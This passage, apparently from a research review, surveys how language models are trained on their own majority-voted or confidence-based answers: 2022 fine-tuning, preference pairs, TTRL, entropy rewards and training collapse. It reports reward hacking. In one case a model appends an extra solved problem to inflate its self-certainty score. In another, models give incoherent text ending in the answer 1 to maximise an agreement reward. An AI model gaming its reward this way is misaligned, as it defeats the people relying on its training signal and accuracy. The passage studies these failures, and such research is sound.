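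The procedure alone should reduce variety somewhat. The rationales were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, but fine-tuning trains the model to produce them at a temperature of 1. In the example with "cat", "ball" and "car", "cat" has a probability of 0.66 at temperature 1 and 0.77 at temperature 0.7. A model that fitted the samples exactly would give "cat" a probability of 0.77 at temperature 1. Restoring the earlier variety would then mean raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1. Voting can sharpen the model further by removing less common answers, which may explain why the best temperature was above 1.

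Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured the entropy directly in a simpler experiment without voting. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 general-knowledge questions, trained on its own answers and repeated the process. Its entropy on these answers fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms). Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed.

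Sumit and colleagues traced most of the fall in entropy to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a sampling method that excluded unlikely tokens. When they removed both, the entropy stayed flat, although they ran this version only once. The result matches the earlier calculation that a model training on its own unfiltered samples should, on average, not change. PaLM-540B probably saw few of its examples twice, so the low sampling temperature and the vote are more likely causes in its case.

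Training also made the Qwen model's most confident answers less reliable. On the fifth of test questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% after five rounds. Sumit and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, so vote share may behave differently. Huang and colleagues' calibration results are for PaLM-540B before fine-tuning, so they do not show that its vote share still reliably indicated which answers were correct afterwards.

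### A new form of self-training

The paper places its method in the self-training literature, citing Amini and colleagues' survey, Noisy Student, and He and colleagues' translation experiments. It describes its contribution as obtaining confident solutions through chain of thought and self-consistency. The method follows the usual loop of labelling, filtering and updating, but it starts with a pretrained model and a few worked examples, where older methods started with a classifier trained on a small labelled set.

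In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Large Language Models Can Self-improve*, one commenter complained that the paper had renamed semi-supervised learning, a decades-old method that combines labelled and unlabelled data. Another replied that the term did not fit, because the paper's method used no true labels. A third suggested that voting makes an inconsistent model more consistent, which should improve it if its knowledge of the world is already roughly right. UL2's small gains fit this explanation, since most of its answers were wrong from the start.

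*Semantic Voting* (2025) credits Huang and colleagues with using the majority vote to filter training data. It also lists later methods that use the vote to build pairs of better and worse answers or to set rewards in reinforcement learning. All these methods need answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options.

A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the paper didn't mention repeated rounds of fine-tuning, and asked whether more rounds would help further. The main experiments used only one. A second round would start with a more accurate model, but its samples would probably be less varied, leaving fewer alternatives to vote on.

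## From one round to many: voted self-training in 2023 and 2024

Few researchers could fine-tune a model as large as PaLM-540B, and many of the strongest models were available only through online services, without access to their parameters. Two methods from 2023 therefore used voted answers as worked examples in the prompt and left the model unchanged. In 2024, researchers returned to training, this time running several rounds on smaller open models.

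### Voted answers as worked examples

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, needed only the test questions, without answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample seven responses to each question and keep those that end in the majority answer.
2. Choose five of these responses, each to a different question, as worked examples.
3. Put the five examples before every question, sample seven more responses and take a vote over all 14.

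The second step favours questions whose sampled answers agree. It calculates the entropy of the seven answers and divides it by the largest possible value. If five answers are 12 and two are 15, the result is 0.31, and if all seven are the same, it is 0. Wan and colleagues mention pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation as related ideas. The method also avoids repetitive rationales, which the model tends to imitate, and examples that resemble those already chosen.

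The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, always with a vote over 14 samples:

| Model | No examples | Five of the model's own | Five written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-62B | 55.9% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| PaLM-540B | 80.3% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3 | 38.3% | 54.0% | 52.6% |

The models' own examples worked about as well as the human ones. The exception was GPT-3 on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 10.2% to 8.7% because most of the chosen examples were wrong. An earlier method, which chose examples by the wording of the questions without considering agreement, failed more often. On one set of arithmetic problems it reduced PaLM-62B's accuracy from 67.2% to 9.4%, while Wan and colleagues' method raised it to 85.0%.

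In *MoT*, Li and Qiu (2023) built a store of examples in advance from a separate set of unlabelled questions. ChatGPT answered each question several times, and they kept one rationale for the majority answer if the entropy of the answers was low enough. For each new question, a search program found similar questions in the store, and ChatGPT picked the four that looked most helpful.

Average accuracy on ten datasets rose from 65.5% with standard examples to 69.2%. It reached 71.3% when wrong examples were removed using gold answers, so mistakes in the store lowered accuracy by about two points. Without the entropy filter, the method did slightly worse than the standard examples on some datasets. The relevance of the examples also mattered. On DROP, examples drawn at random from the store gave 57.5%, almost the same as the standard ones, while the full search gave 65.7%.

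A wrong example in a prompt can mislead the model only while it is there, but fine-tuning on that example stores the mistake in the parameters, where it can affect the labels for the next round.

### The 2022 recipe on smaller models

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, repeated the 2022 recipe on two open models with eight billion parameters, as a baseline for their own method. They sampled eight responses per question instead of 32 and used no worked examples. They also dropped questions without a clear majority, added questions that a model had written, and ran a second round. The table shows accuracy at the start, after one round and after two:

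| Model and test | One answer | Vote over eight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 41.2% → 53.5% → 56.7% | 51.8% → 63.9% → 62.6% |
| Llama-3 8B, MATH | 14.5% → 16.8% → 17.0% | 18.2% → 22.9% → 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, GSM8K | 43.1% → 48.8% → 52.4% | 59.6% → 65.7% → 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MATH | 15.7% → 16.3% → 15.9% | 24.6% → 24.4% → 22.6% |

(Another table in the paper gives the first voted score as 58.8%.)

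The recipe clearly helped on GSM8K, although some of the gain may have come from learning the required answer format, since these models had not been trained to follow instructions. On MATH, it barely improved single-answer accuracy, and Llama-3.1's voted accuracy ended two points lower than it started. The second round reduced voted accuracy in all four cases.

In 2026 experiments with even smaller models, Feng and colleagues also got mixed results from this recipe. A more elaborate method, which weights the training signal using information from several models in addition to the majority answer, did better on every dataset and model they tried.

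### Preferring common answers to rare ones

Prasad and colleagues' own method trains on pairs of responses. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Sample eight responses and count the votes for each final answer.
2. If the majority answer has at least half the votes, choose one response that gives it.
3. Pair this with a rejected response, one that gives the least frequent answer.
4. Train the model to prefer the chosen response to the rejected one, with a weight w equal to the difference in their votes divided by eight.

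Suppose that of eight responses, five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 20. The chosen response ends in 12, the rejected one ends in 20, and w is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. If the correct answer is 15, both responses in the pair are wrong. The method relies on the most common answer being right more often than the least common one, and it does not directly compare the two most common answers.

The training loss for a pair is

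L = −w log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)) − (w/length) log p(chosen)

Here Δ⁺ is the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the round began, Δ⁻ is the same for the rejected response, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z). The first term comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), an established method for learning from pairs of better and worse responses. Its gradient with respect to Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ shrinks as that difference grows. With β = 0.5, the gradient's magnitude is 0.25w at the start of the round and 0.06w once the difference reaches 4. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, averaged over its length.

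These are the results for Llama-3 8B:

| Training | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 51.8% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Voted pairs, one round | 61.0% | 71.5% | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| Voted pairs, two rounds | 63.9% | 71.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |
| Pairs from gold answers, two rounds | 64.3% | 72.6% | 20.3% | 26.9% |
| Gold and voted pairs together, two rounds | 66.6% | 74.8% | 20.5% | 26.9% |

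When each model gave a single answer per problem, those trained on voted pairs scored within a point of those trained on pairs chosen by gold answers. With Llama-3.1, however, training on voted pairs gave slightly better results on MATH but fell 4.5 points short on GSM8K when the models voted. The method also used some labels indirectly, because the researchers used about 800 problems with known answers from each dataset to choose its settings and decide when to stop training.

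A third round added less than half a point. Basing new training questions on the test questions, still without their answers, raised the GSM8K score slightly, to 65.4%. The researchers also tested a version of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 logic puzzles whose solutions are not public. In each round they trained it on the 400 to 500 test puzzles that passed the vote filter and at least 2,000 generated by a model. Its score on the whole test rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, above the 17.2% of a model almost nine times as large that had not been trained this way. Most of the gain came from easy puzzles.

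Weighting pairs by their votes improved single-answer accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points over equal weights. The minimum vote share mattered too, as one round on MATH shows:

| Minimum vote share | Training pairs | Lead in accuracy of chosen over rejected responses | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
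| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

A stricter filter gave cleaner pairs but eventually left too few. The best threshold also changed between rounds. Training made the models more consistent, so Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH for the second round. They also had to sample at a higher temperature to find responses to reject.

If eight samples split four, three and one, the question passes the 50% filter, although another eight could easily reverse the top two answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) excludes such questions by requiring the leading answer to beat the second by a set ratio. *RobustFlow* (2025) extends voted pairs to step-by-step plans for AI agents, which have no short answer. It converts each plan to a graph, counts identical graphs, and trains the model to prefer the most common plan for every rewording of the same request.

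### What a rejected answer adds

Fine-tuning on good responses can also make bad ones more likely, because good and bad responses often share their opening steps. In the restaurant example, a correct and an incorrect response both begin with 4 × 20 = 80. Suppose the model writes this step with probability 0.8, then continues correctly with probability 0.5 and makes the mistake with probability 0.4. The full responses have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.32. If fine-tuning on the correct response raises only the probability of the first step, to 0.9, these become 0.45 and 0.36. Both responses are more likely than before, and the correct one is still 1.25 times as likely as the wrong one.

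In a pair, the step that both responses share cancels out of Δ⁺ − Δ⁻, so the DPO term acts only on the tokens after the responses diverge, where the mistake is.

*Self-training Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning* (Kadlčík and Štefánik, 2024) compared the two kinds of training on a three-billion-parameter model, using gold answers to sort its responses. After one round of data collection, the best versions of each scored about the same on GSM8K, at 46.1% and 47.1%. But when the model trained continuously on new samples, fine-tuning on correct responses reduced its GSM8K score from 43.2% to 27.4%, while three preference methods raised it to between 49% and 53%. The fine-tuned model improved on the kind of problem it was training on, from 26.3% to 41.2%, but it learned to leave out much or all of its reasoning.

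Rejected answers may not fully explain the stability of preference methods. Unlike plain fine-tuning, these methods also penalise moving too far from the original model. In Xiong and colleagues' 2025 comparison, training on correct responses alone came within a point of GRPO once it limited the effect of large changes. This suggests that much of the stability can come from restraining the updates.

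### Higher accuracy, less variety

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) checked whether models got worse in other ways as their accuracy rose. They trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters by repeated fine-tuning, by repeated DPO, and by alternating between the two. They used gold answers to sort the responses, so wrong majority votes cannot explain their findings.

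Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. With Mistral-7B, for example, the alternating method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 61.8% to a peak of 72.8%. The researchers then examined this model in three ways.

They collected the test questions that the model answered correctly only after the additional training. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the earlier version solved nearly all of them at least once. They concluded that training had mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce. But this test is lenient. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and on a five-option question random guessing would almost certainly succeed.

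Responses became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations used with all three methods, whether the responses were correct or incorrect. This is a particular problem for voted self-training, which needs varied samples. This loss of variety may help explain why a second round of voted pairs did not raise Llama-3's voted accuracy in Prasad and colleagues' experiments, although Llama-3.1 did gain from one.

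In the third test, models trained on GSM8K attempted algebra problems from MATH, which are harder and of a different kind. Repeated fine-tuning and the alternating method lowered accuracy. Repeated DPO raised it, but mainly on easier problems. All three methods widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels.

The loss on unfamiliar problems may depend on model size. When Wu, Li and Liu applied the alternating method to Llama-2-70B, its accuracy on the MATH problems improved, although its responses still became less varied. A later paper, *Learning What to Practice*, reports that models training on questions they generate can stop improving or get worse over several rounds, and that unreliable majority answers can reinforce errors.

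### Self-improvement as sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, asked how a model can improve without new information from outside. They suggest that it may recognise a good response more easily than it can produce one. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards responses with a high "self-reward", a score computed from the model alone.

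Their theorems use the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole response. A model counts as sharpened if, on all but a small share ε of prompts, it gives the original model's most probable response a probability of at least 1 − δ. Any probability above one half is enough for greedy decoding to find that response.

The main condition is coverage. The original model must produce its most probable response often enough for sampling to find it. The coverage coefficient is

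C = average over prompts of 1/p(most probable response)

If that response has a probability of 1%, a prompt contributes 100 to the average. A hundred samples then include the response 63% of the time, and 300 samples include it 95% of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the model. Sampling many responses, keeping the most probable one and fine-tuning on it comes close to this limit if the model can represent the result.

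The theory describes voted self-training only loosely, because probability and votes can favour different responses. In the earlier bike trip example, sharpening by probability would lead to 40, and by votes to 25. Coverage is also much easier to achieve for final answers. An answer with a 40% share contributes only 2.5 to the average, whereas a single complete rationale may have a tiny probability and so contribute far more.

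The definition does not require correct answers, so a perfectly sharpened model can be confidently wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues tested whether sharpening helps in practice, using seven models and six tasks. They drew 50 responses per question and returned the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding, and fine-tuning on such responses also helped in the cases they tried.

The theory also leaves out how training on one question can help with others, which is the most likely reason voted accuracy rose in the 2022 experiment. A 2026 convergence theorem applies the idea of sharpening to label-free reinforcement learning.

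Huang, Block and colleagues also analysed reinforcement learning. Like fine-tuning, it needs good coverage when it trains on a fixed set of samples. It can work without good coverage if it deliberately explores unlikely responses and the family of possible models has enough structure for what it learns from some responses to apply to others.

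## The majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, 2025

DeepSeek-R1 had shown that reinforcement learning with gold answers could substantially improve a model's reasoning. In April 2025, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) kept the training method but replaced the gold answers with majority answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. By the end of May, other groups had published rewards based on token probabilities or on agreement in meaning.

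### Vote, reward, update, vote again

For each question, TTRL works as follows:

1. Sample 64 responses from the current model.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the responses for training. Give each a reward of 1 if it ends in the majority answer and 0 if not.
4. Turn the rewards into group-relative advantages and update the model.
5. When the question comes up again, sample and vote with the changed model.

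Zuo and colleagues ran this separately on each test. The smaller and harder sets needed more passes: 80 for AIME 2024, 30 for AMC (an easier school competition) and 10 for MATH-500. The table shows accuracy before and after training, averaged over 16 responses per question:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
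| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 34.8% → 56.6% | 60.5% → 80.5% | 31.8% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

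Nearly every mathematics score rose. Gains on GPQA were much smaller, and one model's score fell slightly. The method also helped a model that had already been trained extensively for reasoning, raising DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. Mistral-Nemo, one of the weakest models, fell from 0.8% to 0% on the same test.

The Qwen2.5 models' gains on MATH-500 may partly reflect recall, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could recite many of the problems before this training. Recall is less likely to explain Llama's 15-point gain.

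Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each. The gain fell from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest, which they attributed to the model's lack of prior knowledge. But the untrained model scored only 25.9% on the easiest level, compared with 36.3% on the middle one, so a lack of ability can't have been its only problem. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens before training, close to the limit of 3,072, and 624 tokens afterward.

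### Beating the original vote

TTRL raised accuracy well above the starting model's voted accuracy, which Zuo and colleagues treat as the natural ceiling for self-training because the votes supply the labels. On AMC, the average accuracy of single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority-vote accuracy over 16 responses. The trained model's voted accuracy also rose.

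The original model's majority vote was never a strict upper limit on accuracy after training. In the 2022 experiment, single responses from the fine-tuned PaLM-540B beat that vote on three of six tasks, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. TTRL's margin is much larger, but its models had trained on the test questions, which PaLM had not.

As in 2022, the most likely explanation is that training on one question also helps with others. Two results fit this explanation. After training on just one test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on the others. And on MATH-500, its accuracy rose almost as fast when it trained on majority answers as when it trained on gold answers.

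### What changed from the 2022 recipe

| | Fine-tuning on votes, 2022 | TTRL, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A training set, separate from the test | The test itself |
| Responses | 32 per question, sampled once | 64 per question, sampled again for each update |
| Pseudo-label | Fixed before training starts | Recomputed with the changed model |
| Agreeing responses | All count equally | Count more when the vote share is low |
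| Disagreeing responses | Dropped | Made less likely |

Lee's digit classifier was already recomputing its labels at every update in 2013, while the 2022 recipe went back to relabelling in separate rounds. With frequent relabelling, improvements in the model improve the labels straight away, but mistakes feed back into training just as quickly.

TTRL reuses the same questions, but the model always trains on responses it has just written, so there is no fixed set of rationales to overfit. This makes TTRL closer to a true policy gradient than STaR or the 2022 recipe.

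How a method treats responses that disagree with the majority matters most when the majority is wrong. The 2022 filter drops a correct minority response, so the model does not learn from it, whereas TTRL makes the model less likely to produce that response.

### How vote share sets the size of the push

Let f be the vote share among the responses used for training. A fraction f of them get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the mean reward is f and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The advantages are therefore

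agreeing: (1 − f)/√(f(1 − f)) = √((1 − f)/f)

disagreeing: (0 − f)/√(f(1 − f)) = −√(f/(1 − f))

The last column below is the sum of the positive advantages divided by the number of responses, which equals √(f(1 − f)). The negative advantages give the same value with a minus sign.

| Vote share | Each agreeing response | Each disagreeing response | Total upward push per response sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
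| 0.10 | +3.00 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 0.30 |

A weak majority strongly reinforces each response that agrees with it, for two reasons. When few responses earn the reward, their rewards are far above the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives every group the same spread, however little its responses agree. This is often useful with gold answers, because a rare correct response to a hard question is worth reinforcing, but with majority answers a low vote share usually means that the label is doubtful.

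This removes a safeguard in the 2022 recipe, where questions with a high vote share contributed more rationales. In the earlier example, the vote share is 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and each share equals the chance that the majority answer is right. In the 2022 recipe, 75% of the kept rationales ended in a right answer. In TTRL, a question with a 30% share gets about one and a half times the total push of a question with a 90% share. As a result, only 54% of the upward push goes to right answers, even though the majority answer is right on 60% of the questions.

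### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

AIME 2024 is an example of the weak-majority case. On average, only 16.6% of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses gave the majority answer. At that share, a response that agrees with the majority gets +2.24 and any other gets −0.45. Only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, yet the model's accuracy tripled.

Zuo and colleagues explain this with what they call a "lucky hit". If the majority answer is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still gets 0, which is the correct reward. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that 92% of the initial rewards matched those based on gold answers.

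That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was right about 13% of the time, and a reward of 0 for every response would have been about 87% accurate while teaching it nothing. The model learns to favor responses with positive advantages, and when the majority answer is wrong, all of those responses are wrong. The improvement more likely came from the 37% of questions with correct labels. On those questions, rare correct rationales got the same large advantages, and what the model learned from them could carry over to other questions.

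The method was also sensitive to its settings. Zuo and colleagues report failed runs on AIME 2024 with a less suitable temperature or batch size. The entropy of the model's outputs stayed high throughout these runs.

### Rewards for certainty

Certainty rewards score the probabilities that the model assigns as it generates text, so they need no final answers to compare. They come from entropy minimisation, which Tent had already used to adapt image classifiers without labels.

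Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested the idea in several forms. Their token-level reward is

r = −Σ Hₜ

where Hₜ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for token t. Another version works with the entropy of whole responses. If the reward for a response y is its log-probability, log p(y), the average update is

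Σ p(y) log p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) log p(y) = −∇H

The middle step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. Without a reward, the average would be zero, as in the translation example. With this reward, the average follows Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy term exactly, but without the labelled examples that constrained their classifier.

Reinforcement learning more often encourages varied outputs. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that the usual entropy bonus rewards them to keep a model exploring.

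A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with entropy as the only reward did as well as or better than the same model trained by standard methods on 60,000 labelled examples. RENT, another method from May 2025, also uses negative entropy as its reward, r = −H. It improved Qwen and Mistral models on tests including GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and GPQA.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports large improvements from one unlabelled example and about ten updates. The researchers had pretrained the seven-billion-parameter model from scratch on text strictly filtered to remove test material, so recall of test questions can't explain every success of this kind.

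### Intuitor's self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a different measure of confidence:

self-certainty = −(1/(n|V|)) Σ log(|V| · p)

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, |V| is the size of the vocabulary, and p is the probability of a vocabulary entry. The sum covers every entry at every position. Self-certainty is zero if all the probabilities are equal, and it grows as they become more concentrated. For the "cat", "ball" and "car" example, it is 0.28 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at temperature 0.5. Unlike entropy, which gives most weight to the likely tokens, self-certainty weights every entry equally, so it also rises when the model makes unlikely tokens even less likely.

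Intuitor uses the same measure, apart from a constant, that Arazo and colleagues tracked on misclassified images, where they treated a rise as a symptom of confirmation bias. Intuitor applies it to all responses and rewards increases in it, which makes sense only if the model is more certain when it is right.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with seven responses per problem and three different rewards. They then tested it on mathematics, on writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and on predicting what a program outputs (CRUXEval-O):

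| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Gold answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On mathematics, the majority answer was almost as good a target as the gold answer, this time with separate training and test questions. Self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics and clearly better on code. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to self-certainty rewarding the whole response, not only the final answer. The trained models also wrote more reasoning before producing code.

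The model had to score its responses with its current parameters. When Zhao and colleagues used the fixed starting model as the scorer instead, the trained model began to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates. This raised the reward while accuracy fell sharply.

Self-certainty also lacks a natural stopping point. Under majority voting, a question contributes nothing to training once all the responses agree. Self-certainty scores are hardly ever identical, and dividing by their standard deviation turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Training therefore keeps pushing the model towards its more confident wordings of an answer it already gives every time.

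Plain entropy worked well for Agarwal and colleagues but led to collapse in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, where self-certainty remained stable.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, used a reward closer to voting. Their method, EMPO, groups responses that mean the same thing and rewards each response with its group's share of the samples. For mathematics, it groups responses using simple text rules. For open questions, a small language model can judge whether two answers are equivalent, so the method also works where exact matching would fail.

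The graded reward changes what happens to the runner-up. In the earlier example, 7 of 16 responses end in 12, five end in the correct answer 15, and four end in other numbers:

| Answer | Advantage with the majority-vote reward | Advantage with EMPO's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (seven responses) | +1.13 | +0.89 |
| 15 (five responses, correct) | −0.88 | +0.05 |
| Others (one response each) | −0.88 | −1.62 |

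EMPO still favours the wrong answer, but it leaves the correct one almost untouched and pushes hardest against the isolated answers.

Zhang and colleagues describe EMPO as approximately minimising the entropy of the answers' meanings. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average update is Σ p∇p = ½∇Σ p², where p is a group's share of the samples. This update increases the chance that two random samples have the same meaning, which usually lowers the entropy as well. EMPO also skips questions with very high entropy, because their answers are unreliable, and questions with very low entropy, to avoid overconfidence.

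EMPO trained models on questions separate from the tests. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on mathematics from 30.7% to 48.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 32.1% to 50.1%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model choose good lines of reasoning it learned in pretraining, and does not teach it new ones.

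### Questions from the model itself

All these methods need a supply of questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed that requirement too by training two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Challenger's reward is

1 − 2|f − ½|

minus a penalty for repetitive questions, where f is the Solver's vote share. It is highest when exactly half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven of the ten answers matched, using the majority answer as the target. This filter removes the weakest majorities, and with them the largest pushes. The labels stay fixed within a round, as in the 2022 recipe.

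After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests had risen from 42.6% to 49.9%, but a fourth round made the model worse. Over the first three rounds, the questions also became harder, and the share of pseudo-labels that GPT-4o judged correct fell from 79% to 63%.

### Citations and later work

The 2025 papers vary in how much of this history they cite. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2022 fine-tuning experiment, Grandvalet and Bengio, and Tent. Zuo and colleagues cite the 2022 experiment, self-consistency and earlier work on test-time training, but not Lee's pseudo-labels or entropy minimisation. Zhao and colleagues cite STaR and the theory of sharpening. They cite neither the 2022 experiment nor the classifier literature, although their reward measures confidence much as the methods in that literature did.

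*TTVS* (2026) keeps TTRL's majority-vote reward formula unchanged, and other researchers have extended TTRL to questions with images. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to R-Zero's two roles.

Much of the newer work starts from the weaknesses of majority voting. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rewarding a single winning answer discards information in the other responses. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak, and lists several variants meant to make training more stable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that there is still no formal framework for when a model's own pseudo-labels are reliable. Nagy made much the same complaint about character readers in 2012.

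## How errors grow in label-free reinforcement learning

Confirmation bias made image classifiers more confident in their own mistakes. Language models trained on majority votes over their own answers can develop the same problem on individual questions. They can also fail more severely by learning to give the same answer to every question.

### One answer for every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) introduced Self-Rewarded Training in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. The method uses the same majority-vote reward as TTRL, but in most of their experiments the training questions were separate from the test questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems in turn, with 16 questions per update and 32 responses to each, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

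Average accuracy peaked at about twice that of the starting model with every training set. On problems from MATH and past AIME papers, training on majority-vote answers worked as well as training on gold answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with gold answers, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while training on gold answers kept improving the model slowly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. The smaller model eventually collapsed on MATH too, after more than two passes through the problems.

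The fall in accuracy coincided with a sudden jump in the reward. After 1,200 updates on DAPO, the model answered every question with incoherent text and the final answer 1. This earns the maximum reward because the reward depends only on whether responses to the same question agree.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, measured a similar collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained on 7,500 MATH problems. The training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, apparently out of a maximum of 2, with one point for agreement and one for a readable answer. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the last 50 updates, nearly every response gave 1 as its final answer, so the model was right only when the gold answer was 1, as it is for about 2.4% of the problems.

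The reasoning sometimes stayed correct even when the final answer was wrong. In one example, a model asked to add the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes correctly found −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave its final answer as 1. Ye and colleagues found that training changed the probabilities of answer tokens much more than those of reasoning tokens.

They attribute the collapse to the parameters that all questions share. In their simplified model, the logit of each answer has one part that depends on the question and another, the bias, that is the same for every question. When the answer 1 wins a vote, the update raises its bias, which makes 1 more likely on every other question too, so it then wins more votes. An answer with a probability of 5% on some question would rise to 28% if its bias grew by 2, and to 74% if it grew by 4.

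Once every response is the same, all the advantages are zero and the model stops changing. The argument shows that a small lead can grow and that the collapsed state is stable, but not that every training run must end in that state.

More samples per question would not prevent this. Wang and colleagues showed that extra samples cannot correct a vote when the model's most probable answer is wrong.

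Researchers on classifiers already knew about this kind of failure, in which a model assigns every input to one class. Grandvalet and Bengio's labelled examples ruled it out, and Arazo and colleagues used a separate penalty against it. This failure differs from ordinary confirmation bias, in which each image can keep its own wrong label.

### A theorem about one question

In 2026, He and colleagues proved a theorem about a process closer to the original confirmation bias. The theorem covers majority-vote training on a single question, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the previous model.

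Let p be the total probability of all responses that give the majority answer. If the model reached the best balance between reward and penalty, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In the earlier example, 7 of 16 responses gave the answer 12. If p is 7/16 and β is 1 (chosen for easy arithmetic), p rises from 0.44 to 0.68, then to 0.85 and 0.94. Real training takes only one small step between votes, so p moves only part of the way each time.

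The theorem concludes that p approaches 1. The rationales that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, and all other responses disappear. It rests on two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Its probability rises with every update.

The first assumption rules out the possibility that training corrects the majority answer. The second must mean more than that the probability keeps rising, because a rising probability can still level off below 1 if the increases shrink fast enough.

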